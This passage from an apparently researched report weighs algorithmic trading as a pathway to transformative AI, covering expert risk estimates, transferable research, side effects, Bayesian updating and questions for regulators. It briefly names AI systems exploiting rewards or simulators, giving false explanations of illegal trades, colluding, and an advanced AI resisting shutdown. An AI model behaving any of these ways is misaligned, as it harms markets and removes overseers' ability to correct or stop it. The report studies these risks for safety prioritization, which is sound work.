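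The precautions might reduce the risk from competition between developers as much as the risk from dangerous capabilities, although the experts thought competition less likely to cause a catastrophe. Ranking the pathways by likelihood alone would miss this. But the figures estimate the effect of a whole package of measures, so they don't show what one more unit of work would achieve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that different experts may have imagined different packages. The researchers warn against adding the probabilities together because the categories overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

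The harm also varies enormously within each category. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's world output, so a bad week on the stock market could count as a catastrophe. The definition also covers human extinction, and IDM notes that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

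The experts rated finance and insurance among the sectors most exposed to AI risks, and one mentioned fraud and market manipulation. This supports work to protect markets, but it is not evidence that transformative AI will come from a trading firm, because a criminal could use a general-purpose model to commit these crimes.

### Which research transfers between pathways

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, it matters a great deal whether a piece of research would still be useful if AI took a different pathway. The next table sorts five kinds of work by this test, based on this report's own judgement.

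| Research | Where it helps | What it would address in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward exploitation | Wherever developers train AI on a numerical score | Systems that learn to spoof or to exploit a simulator |
| Deception | Wherever AI reports to people | False explanations of illegal trades |
| Interacting agents | Wherever many AI systems meet | Collusion and simultaneous selling |
| Market safeguards | Mainly trading | Crashes and runaway orders |
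| Supervision of trading firms | Mainly trading | Hidden systems and weak internal controls |

Economic theory about rewards is a good example of work that transfers. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do. Under certain assumptions, the employer does best with a linear contract, such as a fixed share of the profit. A trading system trained on profit works under much the same kind of contract. But the result assumes that no action can severely harm the employer, which may be false for an AI. A better rule for cases where severe harm is possible would be useful wherever a firm trains AI on a score.

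The same guide divides the dangers of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. All three could occur in markets, where they are convenient to study because researchers can measure prices and profits exactly and simulated markets are cheap to run. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes another problem. If similar agents share a weakness, one unusual case can make all of them fail at once. They reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and their agreement looks to a supervisor like careful checking. This could happen at a firm whose research agents check one another's trading ideas, or outside finance, such as in a hospital.

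Market safeguards transfer less well, because a circuit breaker only stops trading. But lawmakers could adapt some of the existing rules for trading algorithms to AI agents that buy supplies or sign contracts. Forethought suggests building technical and legal frameworks for AI agents in case the economy speeds up first.

Other lessons from trading could be dangerous to apply to advanced AI. Critch and Krueger warn that switching off a faulty machine works for many simple systems but may fail for advanced AI. The system might resist, or society might depend on it too much to switch it off, for example if it distributed food. A trading firm that has easily switched off hundreds of failed algorithms may be too confident that it could switch off a general AI system.

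Good research can also do harm if it makes people release systems too early. Critch and Krueger give the example of a breakthrough that lets one AI serve one person well. Companies would copy it for many customers, and the copies would then interact in ways nobody had studied. Suppose the deception-detection project in the earlier table made firms so confident that they released more systems, raising the harm on the many-industries pathway by 0.2% instead of lowering it by 0.08%. The project's total would fall from 1.04 to 0.48, moving it from first place to last. Because of such risks, Critch and Krueger discuss possible side effects for each of the 29 research directions they cover. They suggest a hedged portfolio at best, and stopping some kinds of work if the side effects are serious enough.

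Timing also affects t, because research that finishes after the danger arrives removes none of the harm. Dickens thinks that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, but forecasts give a 25 to 75% chance of it within five to ten years. He also roughly estimates that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. For trading, a researcher who helps a regulator write one good question for its inspectors may achieve more than one who starts a five-year study.

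### What would raise the weight on trading

New evidence could make the trading pathway worth much more attention. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds of the pathway by how many times as likely it is if the pathway is real than if it isn't. A p of 0.02 means odds of 2 to 98. An observation that is twice as likely if the pathway is real raises p to about 4%, and one that is ten times as likely raises it to about 17%. If general AI's p stays at 0.6, trading deserves the next unit of work when its t is 30 times general AI's at the original p, about 15 times at 4%, and about 3.5 times at 17%. The numbers here and in the next table are this report's own.

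| Observation | Why it would matter | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A trading firm buys computing on the scale of a leading AI laboratory and doesn't disclose what it is for | It could be training a general system in secret | Larger forecasting models |
| A model trained only on markets does well at unrelated tasks | Profit alone can teach broad abilities | Some of its data contained text about those tasks |
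| A firm's trading profit keeps growing fast in calm markets | Its forecasts may be improving quickly | New markets, or gains on long-term investments |
| A firm lets its AI sign contracts, hire people or buy companies | A limit on trading losses no longer contains the system | Routine office automation with human approval |

A model trained only on markets would be the strongest evidence, because it would have few other explanations. Large purchases of computing are weaker evidence, especially if the firm announces them, as Jane Street did with its CoreWeave deal. A firm that bought several times as much through intermediaries and refused to explain why would be more worrying.

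A firm with enough hardware might not need to invent a general system. Critch and Krueger call for careful assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination, to avoid disasters that no single developer intends. To catch this danger, a regulator would have to ask about outside models as well as a trading firm's own.

Supervisors could ask large trading firms how much computing they use for training, what they train and what their systems are allowed to do besides trade. The companies that sell chips and rent out data centres could confirm some of the answers. Without such questions, a lack of warning signs is weak evidence that the pathway is unlikely, because a secretive firm would show few signs either way. Asking would cost little compared with a research programme, and truthful answers could raise or lower the estimated likelihood of the pathway.
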